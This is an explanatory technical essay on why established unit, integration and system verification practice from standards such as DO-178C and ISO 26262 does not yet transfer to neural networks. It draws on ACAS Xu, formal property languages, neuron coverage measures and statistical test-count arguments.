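# Why verification of neural networks at unit, integration and system level is not yet established practice

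## What do unit, integration and system verification mean, and what changes when a part is learned from data?

Verification means showing that a product meets its stated requirements. Engineers verify safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill people, at three levels. At unit level they check one part alone, at integration level they check parts joined together, and at system level they check the complete product in its surroundings. Standards for aircraft, road vehicles and industrial equipment specify what each level requires. Certification bodies (the authorities and inspection organisations that decide whether a product meets the applicable rules) have decades of experience in judging the results. Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. No set of methods for verifying neural networks across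 the three levels is generally accepted.

Validation, which accompanies verification, checks whether the requirements themselves are right. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. Suppose a specification allows a car 60 metres to stop from a given speed. If the car stops within that distance, it passes verification. But if the traffic it will drive in requires it to stop within 40 metres, the specification fails validation, however good the tests were.

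### One controller, three levels

In an anti-lock braking controller, one unit computes slip, the fraction by which a wheel turns more slowly than the car is moving. A unit test gives this function a car speed of 20 metres per second and a wheel speed of 10, and checks that it returns 0.5. At integration level, engineers connect the function to the software that reads the wheel sensors and the software that commands the brake valves, and look for mismatches that unit tests could not expose. If the sensor software reports kilometres per hour and the slip function needs metres per second, both units pass their own tests but the combination is wrong. At system level, they test the controller in a car on a wet road, with worn tyres and valves that take time to respond. Even if every part and connection in the software is correct, the wheels may lock because the valves react too late.

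Engineers draw the order of this work as a V. The left arm runs down from the system requirements to an architecture, and then to detailed designs for single units. Engineers write the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through testing, where they check the units against the detailed designs, the integrated parts against the architecture, and the finished system against the system requirements. Each level on the left supplies the expected results for the tests at the same level on the right, so if a requirement or design is missing, testers have nothing to compare their results with.

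*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how aviation splits the work into levels, from aircraft functions through systems and subsystems down to single items of software or hardware. The standard ARP4754A governs the system work, DO-178C the software and DO-254 the hardware.

### What the standards demand

IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C applies to airborne software. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) points out that all three are based on risk levels, under which a developer has to meet more criteria the worse the consequences of a component's failure.

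Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole system determines the level of each piece of software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the testing requirements for DO-178B. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B, kept the same scale.

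| Level | Effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Code structure that those tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions, MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect | None | None |

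High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. The developer must trace high-level requirements to low-level ones and both to the code, in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) gives the principle as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. In the braking controller, a requirement to release pressure when slip passes 0.2 traces to one comparison in the program. A line that traces to no requirement is either unnecessary or a sign that someone forgot to write down a requirement.

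The tests come from the requirements too. Hayhurst and colleagues list low-level tests of single functions, software integration tests, and hardware/software integration tests on the computer that will be used in flight. ARP4754A covers tests of the complete aircraft system.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those requirements-based tests have exercised. This matters because the tests can show that the intended functions work and still miss code that does something nobody asked for, which could be in the parts no test has reached. Coverage is a check on the tests and does not justify deriving new ones from the code. Tests derived that way tend to use the program's own output as the expected answer, and they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

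Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest of the three coverage measures in the table. A condition is a single true-or-false expression, and a decision combines conditions into one outcome. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, make every condition and every decision both true and false at least once, and show for each condition that changing it alone changes the decision's outcome.

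Suppose the controller releases brake pressure if A (the wheel is locking) or B (the driver has lifted off the pedal) is true. Three tests are enough to show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. The pressure drops when only A is true (TF) or only B is true (FT), and holds when both are false (FF). Comparing TF with FF isolates the effect of A, and comparing FT with FF isolates the effect of B. Plain decision coverage would need only TF and FF, and a program that omitted B would pass both.

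MC/DC is appealing because it needs relatively few tests. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Some expressions in the level A airborne programs that Hayhurst and colleagues cite had 36 conditions or more. At a hundred tests a second, trying all combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

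The other two standards follow the same order of work. Under IEC 61508, a developer tests software modules, then their integration, then validates the whole safety system. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. At the high levels it strongly recommends formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, according to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019). ISO 26262 has separate clauses for verifying software units, verifying their integration and testing the finished software on its target hardware. Integration tests then move up to the vehicle. Its levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Both standards give MC/DC their strongest recommendation only at the top level. ISO 26262 also requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safety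 requirements are complete and that the product satisfies them.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. To compute it, the program multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest of these is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If Vᵢ stands for the numbers in layer i, Wᵢ for its weights and Bᵢ for its biases, then

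Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons (those between input and output) and one output. With weights of 1 and −1 into the hidden neurons, and 1 and −1 out of them, the output is max(0, x) − max(0, −x). An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3. The output always equals the input, but a reader has to work this out from the weights, and no reader can do that for a network with thousands of them.

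A network's weights start out random and are set by training. A training program repeatedly runs examples with known answers through the network, computes a measure of error (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual method, in which a programmer writes rules for the program to apply, because training induces the rules from examples.

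When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and installs the fixed network in the product. The same input then always gives the same output, provided the code that runs the network is deterministic. Fixed weights matter for certification because every update to a network that keeps learning in service would put an unverified model into use. Gariel and colleagues exclude such networks for this reason.

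### The running example: ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifying neural networks uses a single set of networks built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system. Every second, ACAS Xu takes the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

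The logic began as a table of scores, one for every advisory in every situation. Its designers computed them by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain results. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the size of the resulting grid as 120 million points. With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. To fit older certified avionics, it had to be under 120 megabytes. Memory is still limited. Christensen, Stefani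 and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory of one current flight management computer at 512 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. With an ordinary loss function, the network's scores were close to the table's but often in the wrong order, and the order determines which advisory the aircraft receives. Where the table called for a turn, the network picked the same turn only 72–74% of the time. Extra penalties for errors that could demote the best advisory raised this to 90–94%. Because the single large network was fifty times slower than the table, Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

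Each small network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs and returns five scores. In the public set that Katz and colleagues analysed, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,300 weights and biases. All 45 networks together fit in less than 3 megabytes.

How good the copy is depends on whether one looks at whole encounters or single decisions. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 1.451 of every 10,000 with their final networks, against 1.472 with the table. The networks reversed turn advisories somewhat more often than the table did. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the public networks, entry by entry, with the certified tables that encode the operational logic. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99%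 of cases where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in 57 to 70% of cases where the tables called for a manoeuvre.

Some of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Going by the reported sizes, the certified tables hold about 450 million states, nearly four times as many as the table used for training, and the public networks differ slightly from the ones in the simulations. But a network can perform well on average over simulated flights and still give wrong answers at many individual points, and Katz and colleagues did not consider simulation sufficient. Earlier testers had run 1.5 million encounters, which cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the points they tried.

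### Conventional steps, learned parts

The code that runs an ACAS Xu network is a short routine of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, and conventional verification works on it. A developer can trace the routine to a requirement to evaluate the layers correctly, test it, and measure its coverage. Gariel and colleagues add that traditional methods can still establish timing, determinism and freedom from execution errors. But the aircraft's behavior depends on the weights, and the single routine that runs all 45 networks would run badly trained ones just as correctly.

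Vidot and colleagues observe that nobody can link a learned parameter to the requirement it implements, so the argument that the software contains everything it should, and nothing else, lacks support. Many learned functions, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, have no complete written requirement to begin with. The existing process can still be used in some cases. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown it to be workable up to level C for selected applications, including reading runway signs, while standards bodies draft new rules for the levels above. As the table shows, level C requires neither decision coverage nor MC/DC.

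As early as 2002, Mackall and colleagues wrote NASA guidance for a flight control system with a pre-trained network that approximated 26 stability and control coefficients of a research F-15. They went through the conventional life cycle and listed what to add to requirements, design, code and integration verification, and to unit tests. Some entries carry over directly from conventional practice, such as the check that data passing between the network and the flight control system has the right form and scale. Others fit a trained network less well. Code verification, they wrote, concerned the network's software and not its training. For the training they offered rules of thumb, including one that a network with an allowed error of 1% needs a hundred training examples per weight. An ACAS Xu network meets that rule, since its share of the table holds about 2.7 million points for 13,300 weights,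 or about 200 per weight, but meeting the rule doesn't show where the remaining errors fall.

In 2024 NASA published another report on static neural networks trained before use, which still offered only "preliminary suggestions" on the certification process. Which of the conventional steps, from tracing and unit tests to trials of the whole aircraft, can still be applied when part of the product is a list of weights?

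## What would a single network be checked against?

A unit test needs a unit and a requirement for it to meet. Both were obvious in the braking controller, where the unit was the function that computes slip and the requirement gave the formula. In a neural network, the unit could be a neuron, a layer, the whole model, or the model together with the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs.

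### From neuron to machine-learning constituent

Neurons are the smallest parts of a network, but a test that requires one to hold a particular value can reject a correct network. Suppose an engineer takes the small example network of Katz and colleagues, which has two hidden neurons, and doubles the weight into the first hidden neuron and halves the weight out of it. For an input of 3, that neuron now holds 6 instead of 3, and the output is still 3. Both versions are correct, but a test that required the neuron to hold 3 would reject the second. The same problem arises with layers, because an engineer can reorder or rescale the neurons in a layer and adjust the next layer's weights to match without changing what the network computes.

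Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave alike but have very different internal structures. Even if an engineer works out what a group of neurons does, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange that group arbitrarily, which would make any requirement written for it useless.

This breaks the traceability that DO-178C demands from high-level requirements through low-level ones to code. A high-level requirement to identify pedestrians is abstract, but a developer can still trace it to the hazard of hitting one. Nobody writes low-level requirements, however, because training goes straight from examples to weights. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for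 learned parts because no layer, neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice traceable to a specific requirement.

The aviation industry reached the same view through its standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's first publication was a statement of concerns, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. The SAE edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides about its draft standard, people design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine develops the low-level design, which people can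 neither directly understand nor directly trace to what the aircraft needs.

The draft standard avoids this problem by using a larger unit, the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. The developer treats the constituent as a single entity for assurance. It may contain several conventional software and hardware items or be part of one item. Requirements pass down from the system to the constituent's boundary. Inside the boundary, the developer follows a separate process that covers data, training and checks on the trained model, instead of tracing requirements to weights.

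For ACAS Xu, the constituent would naturally include all 45 networks, the code that picks one of them, and the code that scales the five inputs. The scaling code must be included because if it treated feet as metres, even a perfect network would return scores for a situation the aircraft wasn't in.

It is easier to write a requirement for a larger unit, but a unit can be too large to be useful. Salay and colleagues conclude that the unit level no longer exists when a single network steers a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. The smallest part with its own requirement is then the whole driving function, so there is nothing to test before integration. ISO 26262 calls for small, focused components, and Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components.

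### The missing specification

Even a well-chosen unit may have no complete requirement. A pedestrian detector receives a camera image as a grid of numbers, and a complete specification would have to state, for every possible grid, whether it shows a pedestrian. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried writing rules for identifying pedestrians. One rule is that an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this misses someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden from view. Another is that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall, but so are most things in a street. To apply the first rule, a program must also find legs and torsos in the grid of numbers, and nobody can define those in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

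Developers therefore use examples in place of a written specification. They collect images, have people label the pedestrians, and train the network to reproduce the labels. The examples are a poor substitute because a specification also covers inputs that nobody has seen yet. Nothing guarantees that the examples are representative, and the most dangerous situations are often the rarest. Checking the network against the training data does not help much either, because training has already fitted the network to that data.

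Salay and Czarnecki propose that the developer write the strongest partial specification possible and add requirements for the data, which must cover the range of expected inputs and represent high-risk ones more fully. This moves part of the verification from the network to the data. An assessor could check, for example, whether the images include enough wheelchair users at night, although someone still has to decide how many are enough.

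A developer could also set a maximum error rate, such as one missed pedestrian in a thousand. This fits badly with how ISO 26262 treats software. The standard tolerates a very low failure rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random faults, but a programmer can fix every software error on a known input. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each failure on the test set is serious at all four safety levels, yet trained networks normally have some test failures. The aviation committee is more accommodating and bases its draft on performance thresholds and accepted errors.

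### Did hand-written code ever have one?

However, the gap is arguably older than neural networks, since programmers who wrote pedestrian detectors by hand had no definition of a pedestrian either. Salay and colleagues credit this point to Spanfelner and colleagues, who argued in a 2012 paper on driver assistance that functions that depend on perception may be impossible to specify completely. On this view, the difficulty comes from the task itself, and learning from examples may be the only way to do it.

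The reply is right about where the gap comes from, but it leaves out an advantage of hand-written code, which is that people can read it. Everyone knows what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer can read through the rules and spot bad logic without any specification, but can't do the same with a list of weights.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much each of these losses matters. They judged which of the 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262 a developer could still use without a specification, and which without a readable implementation. They counted a method double where the standard highly recommends it, and averaged the results over the four safety levels.

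| What the developer has | Review and analysis methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Hand-written perception code belongs in the top row. A network that copies the ACAS Xu table belongs in the bottom row, where almost all the testing methods still apply but walk-throughs and inspections don't. A pedestrian-detecting network has neither a specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but the score can't exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most 26% of the review and analysis methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply.

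The scores rest on two researchers' judgement, and they count methods without measuring how many faults each one finds. Salay and colleagues had earlier assessed the 34 techniques for single units and found, similarly, that about 40% don't apply to learned parts at all because they are tied to program text. One example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Tests of interfaces and resource use carry over unchanged. Fault injection, in which testers damage a unit on purpose to see how it fails, carries over with the faults put into the weights. Requirements-based testing works only for behaviour that the requirements specify.

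### Properties that people can write down

Engineers can often state some things that must be true of a network even when they can't state everything. The general form is a condition on the inputs, P, and a condition on the outputs, Q. For every input x,

if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true,

where f is the function the network computes. A complete specification leaves exactly one acceptable output for each legal input. A partial one may leave many.

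Collins Aerospace has published an example with three networks that estimate remaining useful life (how much longer a mechanical component, such as a bearing, will last). Each network takes a series of sensor readings over a window of time and outputs a single number. The company used this application in EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with the European Union's aviation regulator on formal methods for learned systems. It also submitted the networks to VNN-COMP, an annual competition between provers (programs that try to prove or refute a property for every input in a given set). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of property for these networks.

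Robustness means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Around a given input x₀, it requires that

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers and ‖ ‖ measures distance. For a network that chooses between options, the decision must stay the same. The Collins properties change between 2 and 16 of the inputs at once, by between 5% and 40%.

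Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, if higher vibration is a sign of wear, a higher reading must never lengthen the estimated life. The Collins properties test shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. If-then properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs are within stated ranges.

A network can have all the listed properties and still be useless. One that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust, and also monotonic, since its estimate would never rise. Only the if-then properties could rule it out, and only in the ranges that someone had written down. Robustness and monotonicity are also local here, because a script picks random points from the test data and generates a property around each. They require nothing of the network far from those points.

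Cofer reports that engineers used a prover to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. As they expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder that was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But when an intruder was approaching and had reached the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away. If the engineers had written down only the first requirement, the network would have met its entire specification.

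Proving even a long list of such properties gives guarantees about only one decision at a time, whereas a collision depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move (*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, 2021).

### A language for properties

To check a property, an engineer has to write it in a form that a prover can read. Most provers accept VNN-LIB, a text format for specifying conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. The network comes in a separate file in the ONNX format.

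Under Property 3, one of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. In VNN-LIB, the engineer specifies a range for each of the five inputs and then states the opposite of the requirement, that "clear of conflict" gets the best score. The prover looks for an input that meets all these conditions. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the prover shows that none exists, the property holds. Property 3 excludes only one of the five advisories, so a network that advised a left turn when the table called for a right turn would still satisfy it.

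*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) argues that a specification presupposes a sufficiently general language to write it in, and therefore uses the word "properties" instead. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format fell well short of that generality. It could describe only one network with one input and one output, and it could not refer to hidden neurons. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The format also lacked a precise definition of its grammar and meaning, so different provers accepted slightly different versions of it.

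The limit to a single network ruled out some of the most useful requirements. Stating that a network is monotonic everywhere requires comparing two runs of it: for any two inputs x and x′ with x ≤ x′, the estimated life f(x′) must not exceed f(x). The Collins properties avoid the problem by fixing one of the two inputs in advance, so that its output is a known number. Other users joined two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that the prover then analyses a different file from the one in the product, and that it can't reuse its analysis of one copy for the other.

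In December 2025, Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query can now name several networks and state that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as when a developer compares a network before and after retraining. It can also refer to several inputs and outputs, such as an image and data about it, and to the values in hidden layers. It specifies what type of number the network uses. The prover may treat rounded computer arithmetic as exact, which can lead to wrong results, only if the query explicitly allows it. Roy and colleagues formally defined the language's grammar and meaning and used Agda, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to check the definitions for consistency.

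Uptake of version 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, though the provers still fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they didn't recognise.

ONNX has a similar weakness. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted its documentation in 2024, it described convolution, the central operation in many image networks, in one sentence, with no mathematical definition. A working group has been writing precise definitions for safety-related uses since 2024. Roy and colleagues found no announced release date for these, so VNN-LIB 2.0, which they designed, can only work around the problem by letting each ONNX version supply its own definitions when they exist.

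The new version also leaves a gap between the engineer's concepts and the network's numbers. Suppose one input is a switch, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Provers work much faster on a continuous range, so the usual query allows everything from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. A prover may then report a failure that could never happen. Researchers are building higher-level languages to deal with such mismatches. One, Vehicle, lets the engineer describe the translation into numbers as part of the specification. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that turns high-level statements into VNN-LIB.

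None of these languages can define a pedestrian. Ideally, a robustness requirement for a detector would cover exactly the images that the camera could produce in service, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. The usual approach is to require robustness in a small region around each training image, so even a mathematical proof relies on the training data in place of the missing specification.

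### Where a complete specification exists

Developers can sometimes replace a requirement they can't specify with a stricter one they can. Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which radar and laser sensors can do with ordinary signal processing. This is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not if the car can avoid only one of two obstacles and must know which one is a person.

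Once a complete specification exists, however, there is less reason to use a network. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to program a component whenever a programmed one can acceptably meet the safety requirement. ACAS Xu is an exception because it uses a network to save memory. Cofer puts it among the simple applications where machine learning isn't strictly necessary and where engineers may be able to show that the network does nothing unintended.

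The ACAS Xu score table gives the right answer at each of its 120 million points, so an engineer can compare a network's output with every entry. With a rule for interpolating between the points, the table becomes a complete specification. The competition's ten properties, by contrast, amount to only 186 checks, since four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each.

But the table was itself a means of preventing collisions, and how well a network does depends on which of the two is the requirement. Boniol and colleagues compared the public networks with the certified tables and found that the networks are often wrong when a manoeuvre is needed. Julian and colleagues tested closely related networks in simulation, where these did slightly better than the table at avoiding near-collisions. Before anyone can verify such a network, the certification body has to decide whether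 the network must reproduce the table or only keep aircraft apart at least as well.

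## How much does testing a network on its own show?

Once engineers have a requirement to check a network against, they need to know when they have tested it enough. They can judge this by structural coverage, which measures how much of the network the tests have exercised. They can also ignore the network's structure and estimate from the test results how often it will fail in use.

### Branch coverage and MC/DC

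MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for aviation software, shows very little about a neural network. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) points out that satisfying MC/DC is either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function. If the neurons use the arctangent, the program does the same calculation for every input and has no branches, so a single test satisfies MC/DC whatever the weights are. A ReLU neuron contains a branch, because the program returns either the neuron's weighted sum or zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of branches.

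The argument about ReLU needs a qualification, because MC/DC is meant to avoid testing every combination. Each ReLU comparison is a decision with only one condition, so on a strict reading the tests only have to make each neuron positive once and negative once. If one line of code handles all the neurons in turn, a single test will probably produce both outcomes. The literal requirement is therefore easy to meet, but nobody can cover the interactions between neurons. Cheng and colleagues proposed dropping MC/DC for networks and using formal analysis instead.

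### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Pei and colleagues introduced a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. In a small example network with two hidden neurons, an input of 3 activates only the first and an input of −3 activates only the second, so two tests cover both.

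DeepXplore is also a program that generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters inputs to activate more neurons and make the networks' outputs differ. When the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a full test set of 10,000 images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three networks that read handwritten digits. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. It also reports that testers could still find faulty behaviour in unusual cases after reaching full coverage.

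Researchers responded with finer measures. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, review about a dozen, including these:

| Measure | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection | Produce a value in each of k sections of the range that a neuron covered on the training data |
| Boundary | Push each neuron below its training minimum and above its training maximum |
| Top-k | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
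| Sign-sign | For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, flip the sign of the second while the first is the only neuron in its layer to flip |

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC to networks by requiring tests in which one neuron by itself changes a neuron in the next layer. The six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network contain 12,500 such pairs of neurons. To find which pairs a test suite covers, a program has to compare every test with every other test, so the number of comparisons rises with the square of the number of tests. Ren and colleagues left the measure out of their experiments on language models because of the computation it requires.

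Mutation testing judges a test suite by its ability to detect deliberate damage. The tester makes many faulty copies of the network, called mutants, and runs the tests on all of them. A test kills a mutant if it can tell the mutant from the original. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, define the score as

mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants.

A tester makes a model-level mutant by altering a trained network directly, for example by changing some weights. The tester makes a source-level mutant by introducing a fault before training, such as wrong labels on some of the data, and then training a new network. Source-level mutants are closer to the mistakes developers make, but they are harder to interpret. Training starts from random weights, so a new network may produce different outputs on some tests even without the fault.

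### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Advocates of neuron coverage assume that raising it makes a test suite better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying this and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images and compared each suite's coverage with its success in making the network fail.

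Harel-Canada and colleagues reported a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and faults found in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. In 44 of 64 results, coverage correlated negatively with how natural the images looked. The researchers warned against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but did not call it useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested why early results were more encouraging. Coverage criteria divide a space into small regions, and adversarial examples turn up throughout that space, while natural examples are very sparse in it. Earlier researchers had used adversarial methods to raise coverage, so the faults they found probably came from the adversarial search rather than from the coverage.

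Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) summarises 19 empirical studies and concludes that more structural coverage doesn't necessarily find more errors. One of these studies, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), extended an earlier comparison to more datasets and networks. Methods that search directly for failures found more of them than methods that try to raise coverage, and networks did not improve as coverage rose. Some alternatives to structural coverage did better. In a 2020 study, mutation scores responded more to errors than neuron coverage did. In a 2024 study, errors correlated with surprise coverage, which measures how much the network's internal values differ from those on the training data.

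Ren and colleagues separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of adding new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a language model handled correctly and made two slightly altered sets, one that left the model's answers the same and one that made them wrong. In one pair of questions, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did no harm, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer. For one group of models, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful ones by 22.1. Across all models and measures, harmful changes added only about 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones.

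The measures were better at detecting variety. In 44 of 56 cases they correctly ranked test suites by how widely the texts were spread, and in 30 of 33 by how evenly the texts represented different categories. Coverage also helped somewhat to guide the search for texts that fool the model. Among 10,000 random alterations, Ren and colleagues found 1,589 that did so. They found 1,604 when guided by neuron coverage and 2,045 when guided by three measures combined. Part of this gain may have come from repeated alteration, because the guided search fed altered texts back in for further changes, and a text altered several times is more likely to cause an error.

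Some refinements also lack basic properties of a coverage measure. NLC, from 2023, uses the variance of neurons' outputs and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can therefore lower coverage. Two tests that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from the score when to stop.

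Kim and colleagues also defend coverage against the common criticism that it does not correlate with the number of faults found. They argue that the number of faults is a poor yardstick for coverage, because a suite made up entirely of adversarial examples finds many faults but leaves ordinary cases untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that researchers have found a similar lack of correlation for ordinary code coverage, a measure aviation authorities have accepted for decades.

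In aviation, code coverage shows engineers which lines the tests have missed, so they can read those lines and check them against the requirements. They can't do this with a neuron that never activates, because it contains nothing they can read. For now, neuron coverage is useful mainly as a rough check on how varied a test suite is. Even that takes effort, since many of the tools need elaborate preparation or have no public code. Kao and colleagues built ADEPT to run several of these tools in the same way.

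### What a run of passes supports

The statistical approach requires held-out data, meaning examples that the developer has not used in building the network. Suppose a network fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of passes is therefore unlikely unless p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough tests that a network with failure probability p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

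(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, with α = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a failure probability below one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. If one test fails, supporting the one-in-a-thousand figure takes about 4,700 tests. The same reasoning applies to hours of flight and miles of driving.

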